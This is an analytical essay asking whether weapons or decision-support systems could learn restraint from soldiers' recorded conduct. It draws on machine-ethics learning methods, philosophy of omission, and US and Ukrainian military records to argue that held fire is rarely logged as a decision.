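# Can a machine learn restraint from soldiers' recorded decisions when holding fire leaves no record?

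## The proposal to learn from soldiers' conduct, and the argument against it

Learning restraint from conduct is the idea that a weapon, or the software that advises the person firing it, could learn when to hold fire from what experienced soldiers did. The older approach is to write the limits down first and build the machine to follow them. Both belong to machine ethics, the study of how machines can come to behave ethically. In *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) find the same split across the field between top-down methods, which apply an ethical theory to a machine's decisions, and bottom-up methods, which learn ethical behavior from data.

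Some weapons already find their own targets. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who worked on the Pentagon's guidelines for autonomous weapons, described one in Carnegie Council's *Army of None* (2018). The Israeli Harpy, a drone that attacks radars, can circle for up to two and a half hours and strike a radar whose position nobody knew at launch. It can recognize a radar by its signal, but a man with a rifle may be a fighter, a guard or a farmer worried about thieves. A machine that hunted for men would need some way of leaving most of them alone.

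### What written rules cover

Soldiers already work under articulated rules, meaning norms stated in words or in logic. The broadest are the laws of war. In Scharre's summary, soldiers may not deliberately target civilians, and the incidental civilian deaths they cause may not be out of proportion to the military need. Rules of engagement rank below the law and are commanders' orders to their own troops about when they may shoot. These can be very concrete. According to Audacy's *Looser rules, more civilian deaths, a Taliban takeover*, a person could meet the criteria for American drone strikes in Afghanistan by holding a rifle, and at times by merely touching a radio.

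Rules can also permit a shot that the soldiers there think is plainly wrong. In 2004 Scharre's patrol was hiding in the Afghan mountains when a girl of five or six came past with a couple of goats, glancing at the men. They realized she had a radio and was reporting their position to Taliban fighters. Under the laws of war she was taking part in hostilities, so they were allowed to shoot her. As Burt (2018) retells the story, nobody on the patrol doubted that killing her would be wrong, and they moved off and regrouped somewhere safer.

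A new rule about children would settle that case but not the next one. Schieman (2024), in *LAWS and the Law*, compares the problem to telling his small son not to hit people. He means something closer to "never, unless someone is hurting you", but he cannot list the exceptions precisely. The law has the same trouble with words such as "reasonable" and "proportionate", and its provisions also affect one another. The Geneva Conventions protect medical vehicles that carry a red cross or red crescent. Yet Schieman, who writes from the US Military Academy, notes that rules of engagement have often let soldiers fire on unmarked civilian cars that seemed to be giving medical care, partly because fighters used such cars to recover weapons. Kwik and Zurek report that many commentators doubt a machine could ever make these evaluations, because they involve so many subjective variables. Most soldiers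 do make them, and those who propose learning from conduct hope that soldiers' behavior contains the know-how that the rule book lacks.

### Three ways to learn from people

In an invented case, a crew flies an armed drone from a ground station, and for twenty minutes its camera has shown a man with a rifle standing near a house. The engagement criteria would allow them to fire, but the crew keeps watching. The man eventually walks away, and the shift ends.

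A machine would process this as a sequence of situations (rifle, house, distance, time of day) and actions (watch, fire, move the camera). A recorded sequence that a machine learns from is called a demonstration. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives the ordinary engineering reasons for using demonstrations. Specifying by hand what a robot should do in every possible state is laborious and sometimes intractable, and letting the robot learn by trial and error can be costly or unsafe. Trial and error is unacceptable for a weapon because its errors would include shooting people it should not have shot.

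Behavioral cloning, the simplest method, trains a model to predict which action a person took in a given situation. Training adjusts the model to give the recorded actions the highest probability it can, by maximizing the sum of log π(a|s) over all recorded pairs of situation s and action a, where π(a|s) is the model's probability of a in s. Shown an armed man near a house, the model does what crews usually did in recorded situations that looked similar, but it contains no account of why they did it.

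Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the reasons behind behavior. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward, a number that scores outcomes, and searches for the behavior that maximizes it. The inverse method starts from the behavior and searches for a reward that would make it the best choice, or close to the best. Suppose the crew thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the man is a fighter, and expects a missile to harm 0.3 civilians on average. If stopping a fighter has value *a* and harming a civilian has value −*c*, firing has an expected value of 0.6*a* − 0.3*c*, and waiting has a value of zero. If the crew waits, its choice implies that *c* is at least twice *a*. The method's main attraction is that a machine could apply that ratio in places the crew never watched, such as a market or a school. The inference depends on the assumption that the crew was choosing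 between only those two options and weighing only those two considerations.

Preference learning uses people's comparisons between options instead of records of conduct. Experienced crews watch the clip and choose between firing now and following the man until he is clear of the house. The model gives each option a score r, and the usual formula puts the chance that a judge prefers A to B at 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores give 50 percent, and a one-point gap gives about 73 percent. The options can include actions that no crew ever took, which a log of conduct cannot contain. However, somebody has to collect the comparisons. Researchers still pursue both preference learning and inverse reinforcement learning, and *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies both to whole systems of values.

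### What the proposers hoped to gain

The best-known statement of the case comes from Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. They doubted that anyone could write out human preferences for a machine that acts across many domains, and gave the law as an example. Turning an entire body of law into a formula for a machine to maximize was far beyond the techniques of the time. They argued that even a literal version would work badly, because legislators write for human readers who already hold the background values needed to apply a law sensibly to a particular case, and a machine may lack those values. Inverse reinforcement learning might supply them by inferring what a rational or nearly rational person prefers from that person's behavior. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020) attributes part of the difficulty to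 the values themselves, which are tangled up with desires that people have never put into words.

Russell and his coauthors were writing about capable AI in general. They discuss autonomous weapons elsewhere in the same paper, as an open question about compliance with humanitarian law, but do not suggest training weapons on soldiers' records. That step is a natural extension of their reasoning, since the laws of war are just the sort of law they describe.

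Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making*, objected more specifically that a system built on hand-written rules cannot reason about conditions its designers left out, or act sensibly while unsure what is right. They proposed instead that the machine treat the true ethical scoring of outcomes as a hidden fact about the world, assign probabilities to the possible scorings, and update those probabilities on evidence.

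Their simplest test, borrowed from the researcher Stuart Armstrong, is a deliberately absurd puzzle called Cake or Death. A machine gives even odds to two theories, one on which baking people cakes is ethical and one on which killing them is. It can bake one cake, worth 1 if the cake theory is true, or kill three people, worth 3 if the other theory is true. It can also ask a companion which theory is right and then act on the answer. The expected value is 0.5 for baking at once, 1.5 for killing at once and 2 for asking first, so the machine asks. Its uncertainty about ethics gives it a reason to find out more before doing something irreversible, which a plain list of rules does not.

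In that puzzle, though, the machine learns by asking someone who knows the answer and gives it truthfully. The authors call the question an abstraction and expect methods such as inverse reinforcement learning from demonstrations to replace it in real settings. Silently watching a drone crew gives a machine much less information than a companion who answers its questions. The authors also leave open who should teach the machine and what to do when teachers disagree.

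Others filled that gap with an assumption. *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) has the machine rely on ordinary human conduct, on the premise that most of what people do is ethical whatever goal they are pursuing. That premise is probably safe enough for kitchens and traffic, but less so for war. Schieman cites a US Army mental health survey that the roboticist Ronald Arkin had used to argue for autonomous weapons. In it, soldiers back from Iraq showed permissive attitudes toward abuse and torture, which is why the proposal emphasizes experienced soldiers, or good ones.

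But choosing only the good examples shrinks the data. In *The Virtuous Machine*, Berberich and Diepold (2018) wanted machines to imitate moral exemplars, as Aristotle thought people should. They noted that accounts of historical exemplars are probably too few to learn from reliably, and that the situations described are too unlike modern ones. Morally extreme situations are also very rare, so a machine learning in the real world would take a long time to encounter enough of them, and staging them without the danger changes the situation. They proposed collecting new data on how many people behave in a set of benchmark situations. They expected participants to behave better than in daily life because they would know they were being recorded.

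They worried about the quantity of data, which more collecting could in principle fix. The argument against learning restraint from soldiers is that holding fire leaves no record, so larger archives of the same kind would not help. Vishwanath and colleagues list only three works in which a human expert or demonstrator decides the ethics. In one, an agent learns to play Pac-Man without eating the ghosts. A computer game, unlike a war, can be recorded in full, including each ghost the player could have eaten but left alone.

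### The argument in four steps

1. Engagement records seldom register restraint as a decision.
2. Where a record does show that a soldier did not fire, it does not show what else he could have done or why he held back.
3. A learner cannot recover what its data omit unless someone adds assumptions.
4. So records of conduct cannot stand in for articulated rules.

An engagement record is any stored account of an armed encounter, such as a fire log, a strike report, sensor video or an after-action report. Firing a missile generates paperwork, but the crew that watched the man for twenty minutes without firing may leave only archived video, with no mark to show that anyone considered a shot. Outsiders know about the girl with the goats because a member of the patrol later wrote a book. The argument's first step is therefore a factual claim about what armed forces write down and keep, and it can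 be answered by finding the records in which held fire does appear and counting them.

The second step in the argument is that even if the archive shows that the crew had the man in view and did not fire, it may not show why. The crew may have had no missiles left, been waiting for clearance that never came, or mistaken the man's rifle for a hoe. In any of these cases, the record would not support the calculation that a civilian's life counted at least twice as much as stopping a fighter, because the crew never made that choice. If the crew did hold back deliberately, it may have done so to spare the people in the house or to follow the man to his commander. A machine that learned to act on the second reason would fire on the next armed man who had no commander worth finding. A reply would have to show that other evidence, such as weapon status, radio traffic, or the pattern across many similar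 cases, narrows the possible explanations enough.

A mathematical result supports the third step. What a person does depends both on what he wants and on how well he plans, and different combinations of the two can produce identical behavior. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) shows that choosing the simplest combination does not solve the problem, because simplicity favors degenerate answers. People can read one another's motives, according to the paper, because they share assumptions, not learned from observation, about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational. The result applies even to a complete record of behavior, so the gaps in soldiers' records are an additional problem. It does not rule out recovering what a person wants, and the hope expressed in the paper is that a few assumptions and enough data will suffice.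 The technical reply to this step is therefore to name the assumption, build a method on it and show that the assumption holds for soldiers. Constraint inference attempts this by working out what a person treats as forbidden from the rewarding options he passed up.

The conclusion compares learning from conduct with stating the rules explicitly. Schieman imagines a machine whose training data contain only lawful actions in war and no explicit statement of the law. At best, he thinks, it would learn something closely resembling the ban on intentionally targeting civilians, but its version would hold only other things being equal, while the law's always holds. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, likewise want norms stored explicitly. Someone can accept the first three steps and still resist the fourth, either because written rules also have gaps, as the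 patrol found in 2004, or because a machine could learn from material that is neither conduct nor rule, such as judgments that researchers deliberately collect from soldiers. There is also a dispute about what the added assumptions are. If the only ones that work are statements like "never fire when there may be a family inside", then the learner is relying on a written rule.

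## What restraint is, and how it differs from merely not firing

A drone crew watched a man with a rifle for twenty minutes and did not fire. A cook asleep at the same base did not fire either, but nobody would call that restraint. To learn restraint from conduct, a machine has to distinguish the crew from the cook, and a list of missiles launched doesn't help because neither appears in it.

### Four conditions

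The usual starting point is the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright's definition of forbearance. In Gifford Archives' *Act and Ability*, a chapter of his book *Norm and Action* (1963), he wrote that a person forbears to do something on a given occasion if he can do it but does not. People do not forbear to shut a window that is already shut, or to change the weather, because they can do neither. Logicians who study obligation and permission use the formula RFp = ¬BAp ∧ ABp, given in Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Deontic Logic*, which means that a person refrains from bringing about p when he does not bring it about but is able to.

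In the weakest of von Wright's senses, a person forbears whenever he can act and does not. In stronger senses he also knows that he can act, or knows it and chooses not to, or chooses not to although he is tempted. The weakest sense is far too broad for soldiers. A man who carries a loaded rifle through a market could shoot any of two hundred shoppers, so by that standard he forbears two hundred times. Adding knowledge and choice hardly helps, since he knows he could shoot them and would say, if asked, that he chose not to. He is not showing restraint, because he had no reason to shoot them.

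Restraint therefore needs four conditions:

- The soldier could fire.
- He had some reason to fire.
- He knew both of these things.
- He held back for a further reason.

A soldier has an opportunity to fire when firing is possible and would serve some purpose. A soldier with no target, no working weapon or no reason to shoot is merely not firing. A sentry who should have fired at a gunman but never noticed him is a third case, because he had an opportunity and missed it. Clarke, in *Negative Agency*, calls this an unwitting omission.

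The word "could" can refer to a general ability or a specific one. *Abilities* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2010) gives the example of a trained tennis player who is miles from a court and has no racquet. She has the general ability to serve but lacks the specific ability, which requires everything she needs to be in place. Restraint requires the specific ability, so a trained sniper who has run out of ammunition is not restraining himself.

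On Clarke's account, a person holds back for a reason if he can act and believes he can, he intends not to, that intention is why he does not act, he stays in control of what he does, and he is aware that he is not acting. He does not have to deliberate. Someone who sees a snake on the path, for example, stops at once without considering whether to take another step. Experienced soldiers may often hold back in this way, and on this account they still do so for a reason.

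A soldier can hold fire without moving, just as a person who resolves not to take a chocolate can leave her arms where they were. Clarke (2012), in *Absence of action*, borrows an exception, a policeman who holds his arm at his side to keep from shooting a fleeing suspect, which a camera might record. But in most cases, Clarke thinks, there is nothing in the world that is the omission. A clerk could still truthfully write that the crew did not fire at ten past two, but that would be equally true of the cook, who was not deciding whether to fire.

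### Hard cases

In every row of this table except the first, an armed man is standing outside the house and the soldier has some reason to shoot him.

| Case | Could fire | Had a reason to | Knew both | Held back for a further reason | Restraint? | Fire log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No target | No | No | No | No | No | Blank |
| Soldier pulls the trigger and the weapon jams | No | Yes | No | No | No | Blank |
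| Orders forbid firing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, the order | Yes | Blank |
| Firing is lawful, but he takes pity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, pity | Yes | Blank |
| He waits for a better shot | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Blank |
| He freezes from fear | Doubtful | Yes | Doubtful | No | No | Blank |
| A superior refuses permission by radio to a rifleman | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, the refusal | Yes | Blank |
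| A superior refuses to unlock a missile | No | Yes | No | No | Not by the crew | Blank |
| He fires a warning shot | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, to spare the man | Yes, from shooting the man | One round |

The fire log is blank for eight of the nine rows, but the soldier showed restraint in only three of those eight.

Von Wright counted an unsuccessful attempt at something within a person's ability as forbearing, so by his definition a soldier who pulls the trigger of a jammed rifle has forborne to fire. He admitted that this was a choice about words and that failed attempts could instead have a class of their own. A separate class is clearly better for weapons, because that soldier tried to shoot someone.

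The reverse case is harder, where a soldier takes pity on the man without knowing that his own rifle is empty. He could not have fired, so he does not meet the definition. In von Wright's terms, he has forborne only from trying to fire. Yet a machine would learn just as much from his decision as if the rifle had been loaded. The reason for leaving him out is practical. A rate of restraint is not worth much unless other people can check the occasions it is based on, and they can check whether a rifle was loaded.

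A soldier who waits for a better shot does so because he wants to hit his target, which is also his reason for firing. Kärki (2019), in *Investigating the Other Side of Agency*, classes such cases as postponing, in which a person may have nothing against the act. If the soldier waits because there is a family in the house, he has a further reason, and he shows restraint for as long as he waits. He may still shoot the target once the family has gone, and a log of the killing would not show the restraint that came before it.

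A soldier who does not fire because he is afraid may or may not be showing restraint. If he wants to fire but cannot move his hand, he has failed to do what he intended, and he may have lost the control over his actions that Clarke's account requires. Another soldier, just as frightened, holds fire because a shot would give away his position. He shows restraint because he acts on a reason, though no one would want a machine to copy it as mercy. The definition does not require the further reason to be a good one.

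When a superior refuses permission to fire, a rifleman can still pull the trigger, so if he obeys he is restraining himself. A missile crew, however, cannot launch without the superior's release. Von Wright would say the superior has hindered the crew, who keep their general ability to launch a missile but cannot use it on this occasion. Any restraint there belongs to the superior, and a machine that learned from the crew's behavior would wrongly attribute it to the crew.

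Whether a warning shot counts as restraint depends on which act one means. Von Wright holds, in Gifford Archives' *The Logic of Action*, that nobody can both do and forbear the same thing on the same occasion. But firing the rifle and shooting the man are different acts, and the soldier does one while forbearing the other. His shot leaves a record, but the log would show the same spent round and no casualty if he had aimed at the man and missed.

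Kärki warns that an outside observer can easily mistake an intentional omission for passivity, and concludes that researchers should listen to the people concerned. Some soldiers have explained in memoirs why they held fire in particular cases.

### Restraint that a rule requires, and restraint beyond any rule

In the table, one soldier held fire because of an order and another because of pity. The first showed required restraint, which means holding fire because a stated rule in force forbids the shot. Discretionary restraint means holding fire when every such rule allows the shot. Complying with a ban is not enough for required restraint, since the sleeping cook also complies with every ban on firing.

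Philosophers call an act supererogatory if it is good but not required, and some supererogatory acts consist of not doing something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supererogation* (2002) gives the example of forgiveness, in which a wronged person gives up resentment they are entitled to feel. Some philosophers add toleration, in which someone has a good reason to interfere with another person's conduct but does not. A soldier who could lawfully shoot but does not is in a very close position.

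Legally, sparing the girl with the goats was at the patrol's discretion, but the men might not put it that way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many people who go beyond their duty report that they only did what they had to. Some philosophers hold that every morally good act is a duty, which would mean that no act is supererogatory, or beyond duty. Military records can be sorted without settling this dispute, by asking whether a written rule in force that day forbade the shot. A lawyer with access to the rules can often answer that.

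Restraint that the rules require should be easier to learn than restraint that soldiers choose. Soldiers under the same rule should tend to hold fire in similar situations, so a learner has some chance of finding the feature they are responding to. But learning the rule would be less useful than it seems, because it is already written down. Rules of engagement also change, so a crew with the same scruples all year may fire in March on a man it would have left alone in January. A learner without the dates of the orders could not explain the difference. Strict orders also hide discretion, because a soldier who would have spared the man anyway behaves the same way as one who wanted to shoot him.

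The people who propose learning from conduct mostly want the discretionary kind of restraint, because they want the know-how that the rule book lacks. This restraint is hard to learn because it is optional. Critics of supererogation, the idea that some good acts go beyond duty, complain that no general rules determine who should perform such acts or who should benefit from them, so a person whom a donor passes over cannot claim discrimination. Suppose ten equally decent crews watch the same man, and three of them let him go out of pity. If pity was optional, none of the ten made a mistake, and more data would not remove the disagreement. A machine trained on their decisions would fire every time if it followed the majority, or spare people at random, three times in ten, if it matched the proportions.

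Some discretionary restraint is probably much more regular than that. The whole patrol agreed about the girl. If most soldiers would too, her case may be easier for a machine to learn than a legal duty like proportionality, on which trained lawyers can disagree.

### The counting problem

A rate of restraint is the number of times soldiers held fire divided by the number of opportunities they had. Firings are fairly easy to count. A burst of ten rounds might count as one firing or ten, but each round left the barrel at a particular moment, so anyone who disagrees with the first count can recount them.

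Held fire has no such moments. Kärki argues that intentional omissions are more like activities, such as running, than like events. George may have smoked three times at a party, but there is no number of times that John did not smoke. We can only say how long John went without smoking, because his not smoking was the same all evening and had no natural point of completion. Clarke makes a related point about a gardener who meant to pull weeds but didn't for a month. The gardener could have weeded every day, or several times a day, but he is not guilty of a separate omission for each time he could have weeded.

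An hour of watching an armed man can count as one decision not to fire, as 60 if each minute is counted separately, or as 3,600 if each second is. With three armed men, each of those figures could be tripled.

The choice matters when people compare soldiers. In an invented example, Crew A has ten five-minute encounters and fires once in each of two, while Crew B has ten hour-long encounters and fires once in each of four. The example assumes that every moment of watching was an opportunity to fire, and that every unit of time without a shot counts as restraint.

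| What counts as one opportunity | Crew A's rate of restraint | Crew B's rate of restraint |
|---|---|---|
| An encounter | 8 of 10, or 80% | 6 of 10, or 60% |
| A minute | 48 of 50, or 96% | 596 of 600, or 99.3% |
| A second | 2,998 of 3,000, or 99.93% | 35,996 of 36,000, or 99.99% |

Every row describes the same conduct by both crews, but crew A looks more restrained when we count by the encounter, and crew B does when we count by the minute. When we count by the second, both crews seem almost never to fire.

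The number of times a crew fires per hour of watching stays the same however finely the hour is divided. Crew A fired 2.4 times per hour and crew B 0.4 times. But a crew can lower its rate just by watching longer. Crew B may only have had an aircraft that could stay up longer, and it still fired in twice as many encounters as crew A.

A more sensible unit would be the occasion when a soldier decided whether to fire. Kärki describes someone who gives up alcohol for a year, forgets about it most of the time, and has to resist only when a host offers drinks at a party. She treats the year as a single omission because the intention stays the same and the person never drinks. Clarke similarly thinks any credit for his twenty years without smoking covers the whole period, including the time he was asleep. By the same reasoning, a crew that decides in its first minute not to fire while a family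 is inside has made one decision, even if it watches until dusk.

If the family leaves or the man raises his rifle, the crew may have to decide again. If another aircraft strikes him first, the crew can no longer choose between shooting and holding fire. Video can show these changes, but it cannot show whether the crew reconsidered. That would require evidence of the decision itself, such as a radio request for clearance or an argument on the intercom.

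## Which decisions the records keep and which they lose

The argument against learning restraint from soldiers' conduct starts from the claim that engagement records seldom register held fire as a decision. Air forces are the obvious place to check this claim because they log every flight, including those on which nobody dropped anything.

### Flights on which nobody dropped a bomb

U.S. Air Forces Central Command's *Combined Forces Air Component Commander 2011-2016 Airpower Statistics* (2016) lists how many sorties strike aircraft flew in each war and on how many of them the crew released at least one weapon. A sortie is one flight by one aircraft. The command's later summaries continue the Afghan series through 2018.

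| War and year | Sorties | Sorties with a weapon release | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan, 2011 | 34,514 | 2,678 | 8% |
| Afghanistan, 2013 | 21,900 | 1,408 | 6% |
| Afghanistan, 2015 | 5,774 | 411 | 7% |
| Afghanistan, 2017 | 4,603 | 1,248 | 27% |
| Afghanistan, 2018 | 8,196 | 966 | 12% |
| Iraq and Syria, 2015 | 21,116 | 9,912 | 47% |

The last column is a poor measure of restraint. If it were a good one, crews over Afghanistan would have become nearly four times as ready to fire between 2015 and 2017, and then less than half as ready within a year. In 2015, the same air force would also have been almost seven times as ready to fire over Iraq and Syria as over Afghanistan.

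The likelier explanation is that the crews were doing different jobs. The command lists the Afghan flights of 2011 to 2016 under close air support, which means attacking enemies who are near friendly troops. Much of that work is circling overhead in case the troops call, and on quiet days no call comes. It lists the flights over Iraq and Syria under "Close Air Support/Escort/Interdiction". Interdiction means attacking forces and supplies behind the front, and crews on interdiction flights often know their target before they take off.

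Most of the fall from 27 to 12 percent comes from extra flights, since aircraft flew 3,593 more sorties over Afghanistan in 2018 than in 2017. If crews had attacked on as many flights as before and found nothing to attack on the extra ones, the share would still have dropped to 15 percent. Meanwhile, the bombing was getting heavier. Dawn (2018) reported 3,714 weapons released in Afghanistan by the end of July, against 4,361 in all of 2017.

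The command's sortie and weapon counts also cover different aircraft. *Airpower contributions in 2018*, from U.S. Air Forces Central Command, gives 24,252 manned strike sorties for the two wars together, but its total of more than 16,000 weapons includes those released by drones. The Afghan figure of 8,196 sorties seems to be part of the manned total, since subtracting it leaves about as many as a year of flights over Iraq and Syria would produce. If so, a drone crew that watched a man with a rifle for twenty minutes and left him alone would not appear in the sortie count, though a missile would have been counted if the crew had fired one.

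The mismatch may explain an odd pair of figures in *Airpower operations highlights from July*, a news release from DVIDS, the American military's media service. It reports that 292 weapons were released over Iraq and Syria that month, but that only 20 sorties released any. Either those 20 crews averaged nearly 15 weapons each, or drones released many of the weapons, or one of the numbers is wrong.

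Better record-keeping would fix some of this, but the sortie would still be the wrong unit for measuring restraint. If a crew bombs a truck and later spares a motorcyclist, the sortie counts as one with a release, and the decision to hold fire is lost. A sortie on which the crew saw nothing it might have attacked counts as one without a release, even though the crew had no occasion for restraint. The share of sorties without a release can therefore be higher or lower than the rate of restraint.

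The published statistics have no column for strikes that somebody called off. Suppose a pilot has a target, permission and a bomb ready, and a controller on the ground radios him to abort because a bus has turned into the street. There may be a recording of that order or a line about it in the crew's report, but the published statistics don't distinguish his flight from the one with the goats.

### What Ukraine's data contains

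Companies are already training weapons on Ukraine's battlefield data. On March 12, 2026, the defense minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced that allies could use it too, on a platform that lets them train models without exposing sensitive data, according to Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026). The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield* describes millions of annotated frames from tens of thousands of combat flights.

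The platform, Avengers Labs, had 5 million annotated frames when the ministry opened it to Ukrainian defense companies, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*. One common use of the resulting models is to steer a drone onto a target after an operator has picked it. Another is to let a machine enter an assigned area, find a target by itself and act "in accordance with the mission logic". In August 2026 Britain signed an agreement to become the first foreign partner with access. Three days later Rozouvan (2026), in *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*, quoted a defense source who said the uses under consideration included decision support.

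The annotators have marked objects, although a system that supports decisions would ideally be trained on examples of decisions. The ministry's list includes tanks, artillery, air defenses, infantry and aerial targets such as Shahed drones. Ruslan Prylypko of Aerorozvidka, a Ukrainian group that develops drones, told CEPA, a think tank, that a company building an interceptor needs thousands of pictures of Shaheds from different angles, and can get them because the collection is so carefully tagged. A tag on a soldier teaches a model that certain pixels show a soldier, but it doesn't record whether a pilot could have attacked the soldier, or did.

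A private collection comes slightly closer. DefenseScoop's *Data from ‘half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage’* (2026) reports that the American firm Enabled Intelligence has labeled its footage for aerial objects, vehicle types and "ground activity". But that last label presumably describes what people on the ground are doing, not what the drone operator decided.

None of these accounts mentions a label for an attack that a crew broke off. They describe the datasets only in outline, so such a label could exist, but an advertisement would probably mention it.

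The crews' own reports look more promising than the frames. Since early 2026, Ukrainian drone crews have logged their missions in Mission Control, a module of the military's DELTA software that replaced two paper forms. Mykhailo Fedorov calls it a system in which "every action is transformed into data". The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Mykhailo Fedorov signs order to launch Mission Control* says each crew enters the drone type, launch point, route and mission. The mission can be reconnaissance, strike, mining, logistics or evacuation, and by early March the system held more than 150,000 reports on completed missions, according to the ministry's *Two months since the launch of Mission Control within the DELTA ecosystem*.

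Holding fire may not be an action in that sense, but it might still show up indirectly as a strike mission without a hit. Missions can also end without a hit for many other reasons. Steckler and Winter-Levy (2026) write in *Ukraine’s AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand* that a large percentage of drone missions fail because of electronic warfare and other countermeasures. A launch without a hit is therefore weak evidence that a pilot held fire. The report would need a field for why there was no hit, and the ministry doesn't mention one in its descriptions.

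### Points for hits

Ukraine keeps careful records of successful drone strikes. Under a scheme called ePoints, drone units earn points for killing or disabling Russian soldiers and destroying equipment, and they spend the points on more drones in an online government market. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s “points-for-kills” procurement system has delivered 181,000 items to the front* (2026) reports that 95 percent of drone units take part. Each claim needs at least two videos, according to The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026), and BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points* describes staff in Kyiv examining every upload before awarding points. In 2025, a destroyed tank earned 40 points and a damaged one 20.

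The result is an enormous archive of verified hits. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit* gives 200,218 confirmed drone strikes for June 2026 alone, nearly double January's figure. Explaining the scheme's purpose to The Washington Post, the head of the agency behind it said, "The more you destroy, the more you receive."

In one entry the newspaper describes, from April 2026, an attack drone found a Russian soldier in a field. He saw it only when it was nearly on top of him, threw his hands above his head and began to run, and the video cut out. A second drone then filmed his body. Raised hands can mean surrender or fright, and to learn the difference a machine would need examples in which a pilot noticed the gesture and turned away. But a pilot who turned away would have no hit to prove, and so no reason to send in the video.

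The scheme also rewards actions other than destruction, such as supply runs by ground robots. *DELTA expands* (2026), from the Ukrainian military news outlet ArmyInform, reports that officials verified 4,300 of these runs in two weeks of December 2025 and had begun to log evacuations too. Firstpost's *How Ukraine rewards troops engaged in war* reports that a unit earns 12 points for killing a Russian soldier and 120 for capturing one alive. Units therefore have a strong reason to document some of the cases in which they leave an enemy alive.

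Captures are probably the scheme's best evidence of unfired shots, but they leave out every soldier whom a pilot spared and nobody took prisoner. And when a capture earns ten times as much as a killing, it is hard to tell from the record whether the soldiers wanted to spare the man or wanted the drones. A learner that tried to infer what Ukrainian crews value would partly be inferring the rewards the ministry set.

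### The objection that everything is on film

The best objection is that forms and points no longer matter much, because cameras record what happens. DELTA carries more than 75,000 video streams a day. *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab* (Ritters, 2026) describes more than two million hours of drone footage open to allies, with over five terabytes added daily. The two-million-hour total may be unreliable, because Reuters reported the same figure in 2024 for OCHI, a separate non-profit system. Police officers in many places also wear body cameras. On this view, the archives include every case in which a drone found a man and left him, even if nobody wrote it down.

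Software could also search for cases of held fire. The ministry says that its detector picks out 70 percent of enemy targets in live video. An engineer could run something similar over old footage, pull out every stretch in which an attack drone had a soldier in view and did not strike, and add the mission type from Mission Control. That would yield a long list of possible opportunities to strike, far better than anything in the airpower tables. The objection is partly right, because held fire often does leave a trace and the claim that it leaves none is overstated.

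But the video shows only the scene. Before counting an entry on the list as a chance to fire, somebody would have to establish that the drone still had a warhead and a working radio link, that no Ukrainian troops were too close, and that the pilot had permission. Other logs may contain some of that, if the military kept them and can match them to the right minute of video. The pilot must also have noticed the man. Good detection software will find soldiers under trees whom the pilot never saw, and the list would wrongly count each of them as someone the pilot chose to spare.

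Video of a drone holding fire would still not show the pilot's reason. If the drone hovers over a soldier with raised hands and then flies off, the pilot may have left because the soldier raised his hands or because of news of a tank worth more than three times as many points.

Labeling could in principle supply what the camera leaves out, but it is already the hard part. In Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day*, a developer who builds drones for Ukraine's National Guard and goes by "Walrus" says that raw footage is plentiful but it is difficult to get enough properly labeled and cleaned data. He was talking about labels that a stranger can check against the picture, such as whether an object is a tank. A stranger who labels a pilot's motive is guessing. Steckler and Winter-Levy note that operators with combat experience annotate the Ukrainian data, so some of the annotators may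 be able to explain such decisions. But asking them why they broke off an attack would mean collecting new testimony rather than using existing footage.

Not everything is filmed, and not all footage is kept. Steckler and Winter-Levy quote a US Navy technology chief who says the fleet captures only "minuscule percentages" of the roughly 150 terabytes of raw sensor data its warships produce each day. In Ukraine, the detector processes more than 100,000 streams a month, which is about one in twenty of those DELTA carries if the ministry counts streams the same way in both of its statements.

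Body cameras have the same weakness. They may film the suspect's hands and the officer's pistol, but they can't show that the officer believed the suspect was reaching for a phone.

### Checkpoint reports from Iraq

Some military records do note held fire, mostly as a by-product. When a car failed to slow down at a checkpoint in Iraq, American soldiers were supposed to signal and shout, then fire warning shots, then shoot at the vehicle, and only then shoot at the driver. The army calls this escalation of force. If the driver braked after the warning shot, there could be a report of an incident in which the soldiers might have killed him but did not.

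The leaked Iraq war logs made thousands of reports from convoys and checkpoints public in 2010. In *Hundreds of civilians gunned down at checkpoints*, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted 13,963 incidents at checkpoints or involving convoys between 2004 and 2009, most of which ended harmlessly. In the others, soldiers killed 681 civilians, who made up more than 80 percent of the dead. Channel 4 News, which used the same material for *Iraq war files* (2010), said it had not been able to verify the documents independently.

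If 681 is more than 80 percent of the deaths, there were at most about 850 deaths, so at least 93 percent of the incidents killed nobody. That percentage is not a rate of restraint, because some soldiers shot at a driver and missed or wounded him, and some of the incidents may have been attacks on the convoy. The logs also tend to begin when a soldier does something, so a gunner who watched a fast car, thought hard about whether to shoot and let it approach without even waving had nothing to report.

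The reports on killings also call for caution because soldiers who have just shot a family have an interest in overstating the warnings they gave. The entries can still be informative. One on a dead driver records that his car was old and its brakes did not work, which might explain why he kept coming, and then lists the intelligence assessment as not required.

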